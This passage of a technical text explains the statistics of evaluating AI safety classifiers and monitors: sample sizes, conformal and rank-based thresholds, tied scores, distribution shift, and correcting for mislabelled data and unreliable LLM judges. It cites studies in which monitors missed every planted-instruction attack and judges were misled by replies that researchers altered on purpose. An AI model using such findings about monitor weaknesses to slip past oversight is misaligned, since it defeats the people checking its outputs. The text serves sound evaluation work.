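independent items. For a rate of 0.05% and a margin of a fifth of its value, that is about 192,000 items. They would contain about 96 false alarms, and any other rare error rate would need about the same number of errors for the same relative margin. Operators can usually collect that much ordinary traffic, but labelling it is expensive.

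Estimating a detection rate takes fewer items because the rate is much further from zero and evaluators usually accept a margin of a few percentage points. Anglin calculates that a detection rate of 90% can be estimated to within 5 points with 145 harmful items, and to within 2.5 points with 562.

All these sample sizes assume independent items, and clustering multiplies the number needed by the design effect. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.5, the number of harmful prompts needed rises from 145 to about 800, from 80 templates. Harmless prompts from the same user or conversation can also be clustered, so 2,995 prompts from 100 users may not support a limit of 0.1%. Sampling one prompt per user avoids this problem if the aim is an average over users.

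Using each label more efficiently can reduce these totals, and so can testing two classifiers on the same items when only the difference between them matters. Computing intervals for red-teaming also requires deciding what counts as one trial, because prompts aren't independent when a tester adapts each one to the last reply.

### Results for each harm category

A test set that is large enough overall can be far too small to estimate a failure rate for each harm category. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested each of 14 models on 20 harmful prompts from nine categories, about two per category. Messenger reports one rate per model, which is sensible because even if a model refused both prompts in a category, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate there would be 78%.

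Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Even with no errors in 15 items, the upper bound on the error rate is 18%, so reaching that minimum doesn't make a category result precise. For smaller groups, a plain count such as "0 of 2" is better than a percentage because it shows readers how few items were tested.

How templates are spread across harm categories also affects the results for each category. Suppose each of the invented classifier's templates has ten requests, one for each of ten harm categories. Each category then has 50 prompts, all from different templates. A category with 4 misses has a miss rate of 8% and a Wilson interval of 3% to 19%. If each category instead had its own five templates, it would still have 50 prompts but only five clusters, too few to estimate how much the templates vary.

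The category with the highest miss rate, like the most successful template, may rank highest by chance, so it needs a second test on fresh prompts. If all ten categories had a true miss rate of 8% and each were tested on 50 independent prompts, there would be a 36% chance that at least one had a measured miss rate of 16% or more.

Combining similar categories gives narrower intervals, but evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results. A Bayesian model like that of Bowyer and colleagues can also share information between categories by pulling each estimate towards the overall average. That can work badly when one category is truly different. If the classifier missed 3 of 5 prompts about biological weapons and almost nothing else, the model would lower the estimated miss rate for biological weapons, the category that most needed attention. When a single miss in a category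 could be catastrophic, it is better to collect enough prompts to estimate that category's miss rate separately.

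## Setting a threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit

Suppose the operator of the invented classifier allows it to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts. The usual method is to score a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that 1% of the sample scores higher. The classifier flagged 20 of 2,000 harmless prompts, or 1%, at a threshold of 0.7, so this method would choose 0.7. But the limit applies to all the harmless prompts that users will send, and more than 1% of those could score above 0.7.

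Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated how often the usual way of choosing a threshold keeps the false-positive rate within its limit. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, drawing harmless scores from one bell curve and harmful scores from another centred two standard deviations higher. In each dataset, they picked the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless items. They then used the known curves to calculate each threshold's true false-positive rate, which was below 5% for only about half of the thresholds. Cross-validation, which averaged the false-positive rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

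A sample percentile is about as likely to fall below the true percentile as above it, so using one as the threshold puts the false alarm rate over the limit about half the time. Collecting more data makes these overshoots smaller but not less frequent.

### Choosing the threshold by rank

To fix this, Tong and colleagues leave a margin and calculate exactly how large it has to be. Their method belongs to Neyman–Pearson classification, which keeps one kind of error below a limit and then makes the other as rare as possible. The user chooses the limit, α, and an acceptable chance of breaking it, δ. The method works with any classifier that gives a score:

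1. Split the harmless data at random into two halves, and train the classifier on one half together with the harmful data.
2. Score the other half, which contains *n* items, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k*, calculate the chance that a threshold at the *k*-th lowest score would break the limit.
4. Take the lowest rank for which that chance is at most δ, and flag new items that score above the score at that rank.

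An operator with a finished classifier can skip training and start at step 2, with harmless items that were not used to build it.

The chance in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. Let *q* be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless items exceed. Nobody knows *q*, but a threshold breaks the limit only if it is below *q*. The *k*-th lowest calibration score is below *q* only if at least *k* of the *n* scores are. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of being below *q*, so if the scores are independent,

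$$P(\text{true false-positive rate} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. If some scores are tied, the sum is only an upper bound on the chance.

The safest threshold available is the highest calibration score, which has a (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of breaking the limit. If that chance is more than δ, no threshold qualifies. With δ at 5%, the calibration set therefore needs at least 59 harmless items for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the same numbers as for a test with no false alarms. The invented classifier's 2,000 harmless prompts are too few for a 0.1% limit, because even a threshold at their highest score would have a 13.5% chance of breaking it.

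In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018) describe a lung cancer dataset that is too small for the rank method. The method needs 59 patients with the type of cancer whose misdiagnosis they want to limit, and the dataset has only 31. Their alternative assumes that the measurements in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. It calculates the threshold from the fitted curves, so it has no minimum sample size. For a safety classifier, the threshold would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution at the highest scores of harmless examples, because a small sample has hardly any data there.

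### Limits that hold on average

Conformal methods make a weaker promise: the false-positive rate is within the limit on average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn. For a new item with score *s*, the conformal *p*-value is

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores} \ge s}{n+1}$$

and the classifier flags the item if *p* is at most α. If the new item is harmless and comes from the same population as the calibration items, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 1% limit, the classifier flags items that rank in the top 10 of 1,001. A harmless item has a 10 in 1,001 chance of ranking that high, which is just under 1%. (The *p*-value is not the probability that the item is harmless. It measures how unusual the score would be for a harmless item.)

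Conformal risk control extends this to errors that come in degrees. It uses the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar L(t)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *L̄*(*t*) is the average loss on the calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the main conditions: the loss must be between 0 and 1, and tightening the rule must never increase it. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, the threshold is the same as the one from *p*-values. An operator could instead treat each user as one item and define the loss as the share of that user's harmless messages that the classifier flags. The rule can be slightly stricter than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) constructs cases in which the average loss is almost 2/(*n* + 1) below the limit, or 0.2 percentage points with 1,000 items.

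Upper-confidence-bound methods, like the rank method, keep the false-positive rate within the limit with a stated probability. They calculate an upper bound on that rate at each threshold, for example with 95% confidence, and use the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit. With the exact Clopper–Pearson bound, this is equivalent to the rank method.

Here is what the three rules give with 1,000 independent harmless scores, no ties and a limit of 1%:

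| Rule | Calibration scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate is over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

The conformal rule allows one fewer false alarm than the plain quantile. This brings the average false alarm rate within the limit, but nearly half of calibration sets still give a threshold whose rate exceeds it. An operator who sets hundreds of thresholds, or a new one every week, may care mostly about the average, but someone who has to defend one particular threshold needs the 95% rule.

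The 95% rule raises the threshold, which causes more misses. A larger calibration set reduces this effect. With 10,000 scores, the rule allows 83 above the threshold, and the average true false-alarm rate rises from 0.50% to 0.84%.

### How much the realised rate varies

A conformal threshold set on 1,000 scores with a 1% limit will have an actual false-positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. Smaller sets give wider ranges. Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) measured this variation in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, using a detector of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. They split 1,000 unmarked responses at random into 200 for calibration and 800 for testing, and repeated this 20 times with a limit of 5%. The false-positive rate on the test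 responses averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62% across splits.

The standard deviation over the 20 splits was 1.82 percentage points, close to what chance alone would produce with samples of these sizes. Nothing was wrong with the detector or the data. An operator who made only one split could have gotten any of those 20 thresholds and would have reported it as a 5% threshold.

### What the rules assume

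Every rule here assumes the calibration items come from the same population as the harmless items the classifier will score later. The conformal rules require exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration items and the new item is equally likely. The 95% rule requires independent items, and Gao points out that exchangeability alone isn't enough. Clustered prompts, such as several from each user, generally satisfy neither condition, so sampling one prompt per user helps here too.

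If the limit applies to whole tasks, Gao uses each task's highest score as one calibration item and applies the rank method to those scores. A 5% limit at 95% confidence then requires at least 59 tasks, however many steps they contain.

The classifier also has to stay unchanged after calibration. If the developers retrain it or reword its instructions, the old scores no longer show how the new version ranks harmless items. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recommends collecting a new set of harmless items after any such change, scoring it with the new version and recalculating the threshold before release.

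Like test items, calibration items must be separate from the training data. They also can't be used as test items. The rule fixes in advance how many calibration scores will be above the threshold, so counting them doesn't show how well the threshold works.

It is hard to collect an unbiased sample of harmless items. Bista and colleagues warn that confirmed harmless examples tend to come from particular routes, such as automatic clearance by the system. If an operator collects only prompts that an earlier version let through, the sample will lack the highest-scoring harmless prompts, and the new threshold will be too low.

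### Tied scores and coarse grids

The rank method flags items that score strictly above the threshold. This matters little when scores rarely repeat, but many language models return only a few round numbers as scores. Suppose that 3 of 1,000 harmless prompts score 1.0 and another 30 score 0.95. A threshold of 0.95 flags only the first 3, or 0.3%. Any lower threshold also flags the 30 tied prompts, which raises the rate to at least 3.3%. No threshold gives a rate near 1%, so an operator with a 1% limit has to accept a rate of 0.3% and miss more harmful prompts.

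Bista and colleagues studied this with 39,935 emails from public collections. They scored each email for signs of phishing or spam with BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. BERT produced 1,176 distinct scores, while Claude produced 11 and GPT-4o produced 10. They used several methods to set a threshold for a 1% limit on false alarms. The conformal threshold came from 2,000 legitimate emails, and the others came from a separate validation set with 1,705. They tested every threshold on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 unwanted ones.

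| Model | Distinct scores | False positives, validation threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, validation threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave exactly the same results as the plain validation threshold for all three models. Isotonic regression, which maps scores to probabilities with a step function that never decreases, also changed nothing for Claude and GPT-4o.

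Tied scores are a more likely cause of Claude's drop from 4.0% to 0.8% than the conformal correction or sampling error. The 99th percentile may have fallen on a tied score, and the validation rule may have flagged the whole tied group. The conformal correction alone can't explain the drop, because with 2,000 calibration emails and a 1% limit, the conformal rule allows 19 scores above the threshold and the plain quantile allows 20. Sampling error is implausible because a threshold with a true rate of 4% would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, so it should have failed the 1% limit. If ties were the cause, a plain quantile that handled them correctly would have done about as well as the conformal rule.

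Increasing the number of distinct scores helps more than improving the rule for setting the threshold. Bista and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers. A single run gave 33 distinct scores, and the conformal threshold caught 28.5% of unwanted emails. Averaging three runs gave 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Averaging requires three runs per email instead of one, and the three-run procedure has to be in place before calibration.

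Breaking ties at random takes fewer resources. The system flags a random share of the tied items, with the share set to bring the overall false-positive rate close to the limit. For GPT-4o, this raised recall from 56.4% to 80.0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, but the outcome for 17.2% of the test emails then depended on the random draw. A safety classifier that worked this way would sometimes pass a harmful prompt it had flagged earlier, so attackers would benefit from resending it.

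### Searching over several settings

The rank method needs no correction for choosing one threshold from many, because the rank depends only on *n*, α and δ, so the operator knows it before seeing any scores. Selection becomes a problem when the operator also uses the calibration data to make other choices, such as which classifier to deploy, how to word its instructions or how many runs to average.

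Suppose the operator tries ten settings, each with 1,000 calibration scores and the 95% rule for a 1% limit. Each threshold has a 3% chance of breaking the limit, so if the settings behave independently, there is a 25% chance that at least one threshold breaks it. If the operator then keeps the setting with the highest detection rate, they are more likely to pick one that breaks the limit, because a threshold that is too low also raises the detection rate.

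A simultaneous bound holds for every setting at once, so it holds for whichever one the operator picks. The simplest version is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With ten settings, δ for each setting falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the number of calibration scores allowed above the threshold falls from four to two.

Searching over more settings requires a stricter test for each one. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared ways of deciding when to trust an image classifier, using five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three calibration sizes. That makes 315 combinations, so each had to pass at a significance level of about 0.016%. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit on errors among accepted predictions, the best score's observed error rate was 2.05%, well below the limit. With 250 images, two of the five scores had no threshold that passed. In such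 cases, Gogulapati's code returns "not certified" and leaves the error rate undefined, which is better than reporting the 0% that comes from accepting nothing.

Systems with two stages, like the classifiers described earlier, have two thresholds to set together. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) chooses the pair from the observed calibration scores and corrects for every pair that could have arisen, up to *n*<sup>2</sup> of them. With 1,000 scores, correcting for a million pairs means that no pair could pass a 1% limit at 95% confidence, even with no false alarms. If the operator fixed a grid of 100 pairs in advance, a pair could pass with at most one false alarm.

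The grid of cutoffs has to be chosen before the calibration data are available. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) tests ten cutoffs, each at a 1% error level, for a combined 10% chance of error. For one dataset, the calibration data were already available when the study applied the grid, so it presents those results as descriptive only. The study's guarantee covers one model, one score and one target at a time. Someone who ran the procedure on five models and reported the best would need a further correction.

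Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids the Bonferroni penalty. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a version with 200 evenly spaced thresholds. Applied to false alarms, the method would start with the strictest threshold and move to looser ones, testing each at the full δ and stopping at the first failure. The operator could end up with an unsafe threshold only by wrongly passing the first unsafe one in the sequence, which has at most a δ chance of happening.

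Some operators want to adjust the threshold after seeing how it performs. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) develops bounds that allow this because they hold for all thresholds at once. With these bounds, however, the test on average flags fewer of the items it should.

### Meeting the limit while missing the harm

None of these rules uses harmful items, so a threshold can satisfy any of them and still miss every harmful item. Gao tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, in some cases together with its visible text, and set their thresholds by the rank method at 95% confidence. The four benchmarks tested whether the monitors could predict four different outcomes: whether an input was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted by an attacker, and whether a web-browsing agent would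 fail its task.

| Prediction | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | False positives at the 5% limit | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% |
| Planted instruction | 100 | 0.922 | 0% | 0 of 38 |
| Failed web task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

In the third row, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts at a task, while the threshold applies to the highest score in a set of ten attempts, and the highest of ten harmless scores is often high. The primary monitor on this benchmark, evaluated on whole sets, had an AUROC of only 0.80 and detected 2 of the 38. The sample is also small, and Gao had planned for at least 40 positive cases. Even so, with no detections in 38 cases, the true detection rate is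 very unlikely to be above about 8%.

The 23 harmless units in the last row were too few to set a usable threshold, since a 5% limit needs 59 and a 10% limit needs 29. Gao's software set the threshold to infinity and flagged nothing. The resulting false-positive rate was zero, but Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, had better results with monitors that check a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. They calibrated a single threshold on whole sequences, using conformal risk control in one version and an upper confidence bound in the other. They tested both versions on detecting wrong answers to maths problems and harmful content in two collections of conversations and replies. Each version kept false alarms within its own guarantee in every test.

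The share of bad outputs caught depended on which score the monitor used. On one harmful-content collection, a classifier trained to spot harm partway through a reply caught nearly every harmful sequence. On the other, detection with a general-purpose safety classifier stayed below 80%. For the maths problems, Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that needs no separate model, based on the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. At a false-alarm limit of around 30%, this score caught about half of the wrong answers, while a dedicated checking model caught over 90%. Many of the limits tested were far looser than a consumer product could accept, so the results are stronger evidence that the calibration works than that the monitors would be useful at a 1% limit.

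They compared their single threshold with *E-valuator* (2025), which combines the scores so far into a running measure of evidence that a task is going wrong. E-valuator often caught more wrong answers but raised its alarm later than the single threshold, which typically did so about halfway through a wrong solution. One version of E-valuator, whose guarantee relies on estimating score distributions accurately, exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on the weaker of the two models tested.

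The same rules can limit misses instead if the operator calibrates on harmful items. Schirmer and colleagues did this for the maths problems and kept missed errors within the limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms. The invented classifier has too little data for a 5% limit on misses, which needs 59 adversarial units, because counting each template once leaves only 50. Even with enough data, the guarantee would cover only attacks like those in the calibration set.

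### Subgroups and changed traffic

A limit on the overall false-positive rate allows much higher rates in particular groups. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a monitor based on visible text had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging app Slack. The monitor raised only two false alarms, both on Slack tasks, so the 14.3% figure is very imprecise. But the overall limit would have permitted that rate even if a large sample had confirmed it.

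Calibrating each group separately gives each its own guarantee. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves this for conformal thresholds, because a new item is still equally likely to take any place in the ranking within its group. For a 1% limit, each group needs at least 99 harmless items of its own with the conformal rule and 299 with the 95% rule. An operator who wanted 95% confidence that the limit held in all 20 languages at once would need at least 597 per language with a Bonferroni correction, or about 12,000 in total.

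More calibration data from the same source won't help if the traffic differs from that source. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to get past a model's safeguards. One version's false-positive rate was limited to 0.1% on validation data but reached 6% on test text, with most of the errors coming from two sources of harmless prompts. Xiao set a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies for either of two models. Zero flags in 192 independent replies would give a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on the false-positive rate. On new request templates and document formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 36% from the other.

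In Gao's test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 10% gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculated that if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only 0.17%. A difference between the two sets of tasks therefore explains the excess much better than bad luck in the calibration sample.

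Bista and colleagues give a bound for such cases. If the old and new distributions of harmless items differ by at most ε in the probability they assign to any event, a conformal limit of α becomes α + ε. A shift of five percentage points could therefore turn a 1% limit into 6%. Operators can't know ε for traffic they haven't seen, so the bound mostly shows how small a shift could push false alarms past a strict limit. The increase was smaller in their own test of a change in source, where BERT's false-positive rate was 2.1% after they calibrated on one collection of legitimate emails and tested on another.

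Monitoring after release can catch some of these changes, but operators can also estimate their effect beforehand by holding out each source of harmless data in turn when they set the threshold. If a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the other sources gives 10% on the held-out source, a new kind of customer might cause a rise of roughly that size.

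## Correcting for wrong labels and unreliable judges

The rates and thresholds so far assume that every label is correct. But a "harmless" prompt in a test set is one that a judge labeled harmless, and judges make mistakes.

Policy experts usually give the most reliable labels, but they are slow and expensive. Crowd workers are cheaper, and language models can label millions of items for very little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with human labels on chatbot replies to attacks. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves, and a labelling company's workers labelled another 4,272 after passing a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

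Some disagreement between labellers is random, caused by slips and borderline cases. If three people each make independent mistakes on 5% of items, their majority verdict is wrong on only 0.7%. Voting can't remove systematic errors, which labellers share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. For an operator whose policy prohibits only usable help, the harmful labels on replies with unworkable instructions would be wrong however many people voted.

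Even random labelling mistakes can bias the measured rate of harmful replies when the true rate is small. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a labeller mislabels 5% of the harmful replies and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the labeller will mark about 50 harmless replies as harmful and less than one harmful reply as harmless, so the measured rate will be about 5.9% instead of 1%.

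### Small label errors and small rates

Suppose a classifier has a true false-positive rate of 0.05%, and evaluators test it on 100,000 prompts labelled harmless. If 0.5% of those prompts are actually harmful and the classifier flags them all, it correctly flags 500 harmful prompts and wrongly flags about 50 harmless ones. The evaluators count all of these, about 550, as false positives and report a rate of 0.55%, eleven times the true rate.

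In general, if a share η of the items labelled harmless are harmful, the measured false-positive rate is

$$(1-\eta)F+\eta D$$

where *F* is the true false-positive rate and *D* is the detection rate on the mislabelled items. When *F* is much smaller than η, the result mostly measures the labelling. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Even a tenth of that would be enough to cause the error above. In the invented classifier's test, ten mislabelled prompts among the 2,000 harmless ones could account for half of its 20 false alarms.

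Correcting the false-positive rate takes fairly little work. Every false alarm is a flagged item, so reviewers can recheck the 550 flagged prompts instead of all 100,000. Rechecking only flagged prompts isn't enough to correct the miss rate, because it leaves out harmful prompts that were labeled harmless and that the classifier let through. Evaluators who recheck only the classifier's apparent errors will tend to make it look better than it is.

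### The Rogan–Gladen correction

When a judge labels too many items for people to recheck, evaluators can measure its error rates on a smaller sample and use them to correct the total. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

For a judge of attacks, sensitivity (Se) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as failures. If the true success rate is θ, the judge reports an average rate of

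$$p=\theta\,\text{Se}+(1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})$$

The first term is the real successes it recognises, and the second is the failures it mistakes for successes. Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 reports a success rate of 6%. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 12 really succeeded. The judge labelled about 11 of those as successes, along with about 49 of the 988 failures.

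This judge would report an attack success rate of 5% for a system that no attack had beaten. It overstates true rates below one in three and understates higher rates, because missed successes then outnumber false ones. Attack success rates on well-defended systems are usually low, so the judge's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity.

The denominator is the judge's Youden index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge does better than guessing. When the denominator is close to zero, it magnifies every error in the numerator.

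### Uncertainty about the judge

The judge's error rates are estimates too. In the example, a specificity of 0.94 would give a corrected rate of exactly zero, and 0.96 would give 2.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the standard error. With *n* judged attacks, and human labels on *m*<sub>0</sub> failed and *m*<sub>1</sub> successful ones, it is approximately

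$$\frac{1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}$$

Suppose the 6% came from 1,000 independent attacks, and the judge's error rates were estimated from human labels on 200 failed attacks and 100 successful ones. The corrected estimate of 1.2% then has a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the judge's error rates were known exactly. The interval recommended by Lee and colleagues, which also adjusts for small samples, is 0% to 4.8%. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be 4.7% to 7.6%, far above the corrected estimate.

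Judging more attacks would barely reduce the standard error. Even with a million, it would be 1.8 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about specificity. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind as a pilot, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds. Here, their rule would assign about eleven times as many labels to failed attacks as to successful ones.

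Lee and colleagues tested their interval on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. The interval's coverage stayed close to 95% at each of 21 true rates, with 10,000 repetitions per rate. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

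When the true rate is low, using the human labels directly can be better than using them to correct a judge. If people simply read 300 random attacks in the example and counted the successes, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, less than a third of the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues give a formula for when a corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and unlimited judged items, the true rate has to be between about 6% and 94%. (Prediction-powered estimates, which combine human labels and judge verdicts in another way, can use the labels more efficiently.)

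If the judge reports fewer successes than its false positives alone should produce, the corrected rate is negative. A reported rate of 4% in the example would give −1.2%. Evaluators should report this as zero along with the interval, which is 0% to 2.3% for 1,000 attacks. They should keep the negative value when calculating averages and differences, because rounding negative results up to zero would bias an average upwards. If the whole interval is below zero, the judge's specificity on these attacks probably differs from its specificity on the labelled sample.

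The formula also assumes that items are independent, but attacks built from the same template are not. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this kind of clustering in a study of peer reviews, where a model judged whether pairs of comments made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. Evaluators could do the same by resampling attack templates instead of papers.

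### One judge, two systems

A judge can have different error rates on different systems, even if its overall accuracy is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Its labels give a success rate of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. Those figures imply that it mistakes 30% of failures for successes on the first system but only 16% on the second.

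When attacks rarely succeed, smaller differences in the judge's error rates between systems can reverse a comparison. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against system A and 3% against system B, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both. If its specificity is 0.95 on A and 0.99 on B, the measured success rates will be about 5.9% for A and 3.7% for B, so A looks worse even though it is safer.

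Chouldechova and colleagues report that Claude 2.1, an earlier Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often misclassified as harmful compliance, an error that was rare on other models. Attacks can also differ in how often they cause judging errors, since some make the model write confused or invented material that judges label as successful attacks.

Correcting both systems' scores with judge error rates measured on only one system can make the comparison less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small open models on biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two model judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, the estimated gaps widened to 33.0 and 21.8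 points, and neither interval included zero.

The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One judge had a Youden index of 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals became too wide to be useful. One interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Lee and colleagues defend reusing a judge's error rates when the true success rate changes, provided the judge's behaviour depends only on whether an item is actually correct. Fiedler found that this condition can fail when the model changes. Checking for differences between the models may not catch the problem. On maths questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the intervals for the difference in Youden index included zero for both judges, but applying the same correction to both models still put Gemma clearly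 behind. Evaluators who want to compare two systems therefore need human labels for outputs from each.

### Judges and adversarial replies

Developers usually validate judges on ordinary replies, but attacks can produce very different text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. An automatic judge picked out the replies it considered harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

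The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, since another judge's AUROC on one model's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

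These figures probably understate how well the judges would do on all replies to attacks, because the first judge had already removed most of the obvious refusals. For the same reason, we can't use them to calculate any judge's sensitivity or specificity on the full set of replies. But they show that a judge's positive verdict on an adversarial reply can be weak evidence.

Adding more judges may not help, because judges make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When the other three judges were all wrong about a reply, the fourth judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Some of these shared errors may instead be mistakes in the human labels, which would make every judge look wrong.

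Attacks that sample many replies benefit most from a judge's false positives. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 and independent errors has a 92% chance of labeling at least one of 50 harmless replies a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. That adjustment removes false successes but can't add back successes the judge missed. For attacks with many attempts, evaluators should measure the judge's error rates on whole requests, including all their replies.

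Judges can also miss harm because of how a reply is written. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, then on versions that a language model had rewritten in other styles. Human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, but one judge's miss rate rose from 12% to 36% when the replies read like stories. Deliberate manipulation had a larger effect. One judge missed 2% of the original harmful replies, but all of them after the researchers altered them to mislead it.

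### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless also distort the threshold. They tend to score high, which pushes the threshold up and makes the classifier miss more harm than the false-positive limit requires. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% limit, the 95% rule allows four scores above the threshold. If five of the prompts are actually harmful and have the highest scores, the threshold will be above every harmless score in the set.

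*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which at most 5% of harmless items may be flagged, and 15% of the items labelled harmless are harmful. A threshold that flags 5% of the items labelled harmless flags only 0.6% of the truly harmless ones. It detects 30% of harmful items, compared with 64% for a threshold set with correct labels.

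Their noise-adjusted version of the rank method estimates how many of the apparent false alarms are due to wrong labels. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> now be the share of items labelled harmless that really are harmless, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the share of items labelled harmful that are really harmless. If a threshold flags a share *F̃* of the items labelled harmless and *D̃* of those labelled harmful, the false-positive rate is too high by

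$$\frac{1-m_0}{m_0-m_1}\,(\tilde D-\tilde F)$$

The method has four steps:

1. Split the items labelled harmless into three parts and those labelled harmful into two. Train the classifier on one part of each.
2. Score the second harmless part. Each score is a possible threshold, and the rank method gives an upper bound on its apparent false-positive rate.
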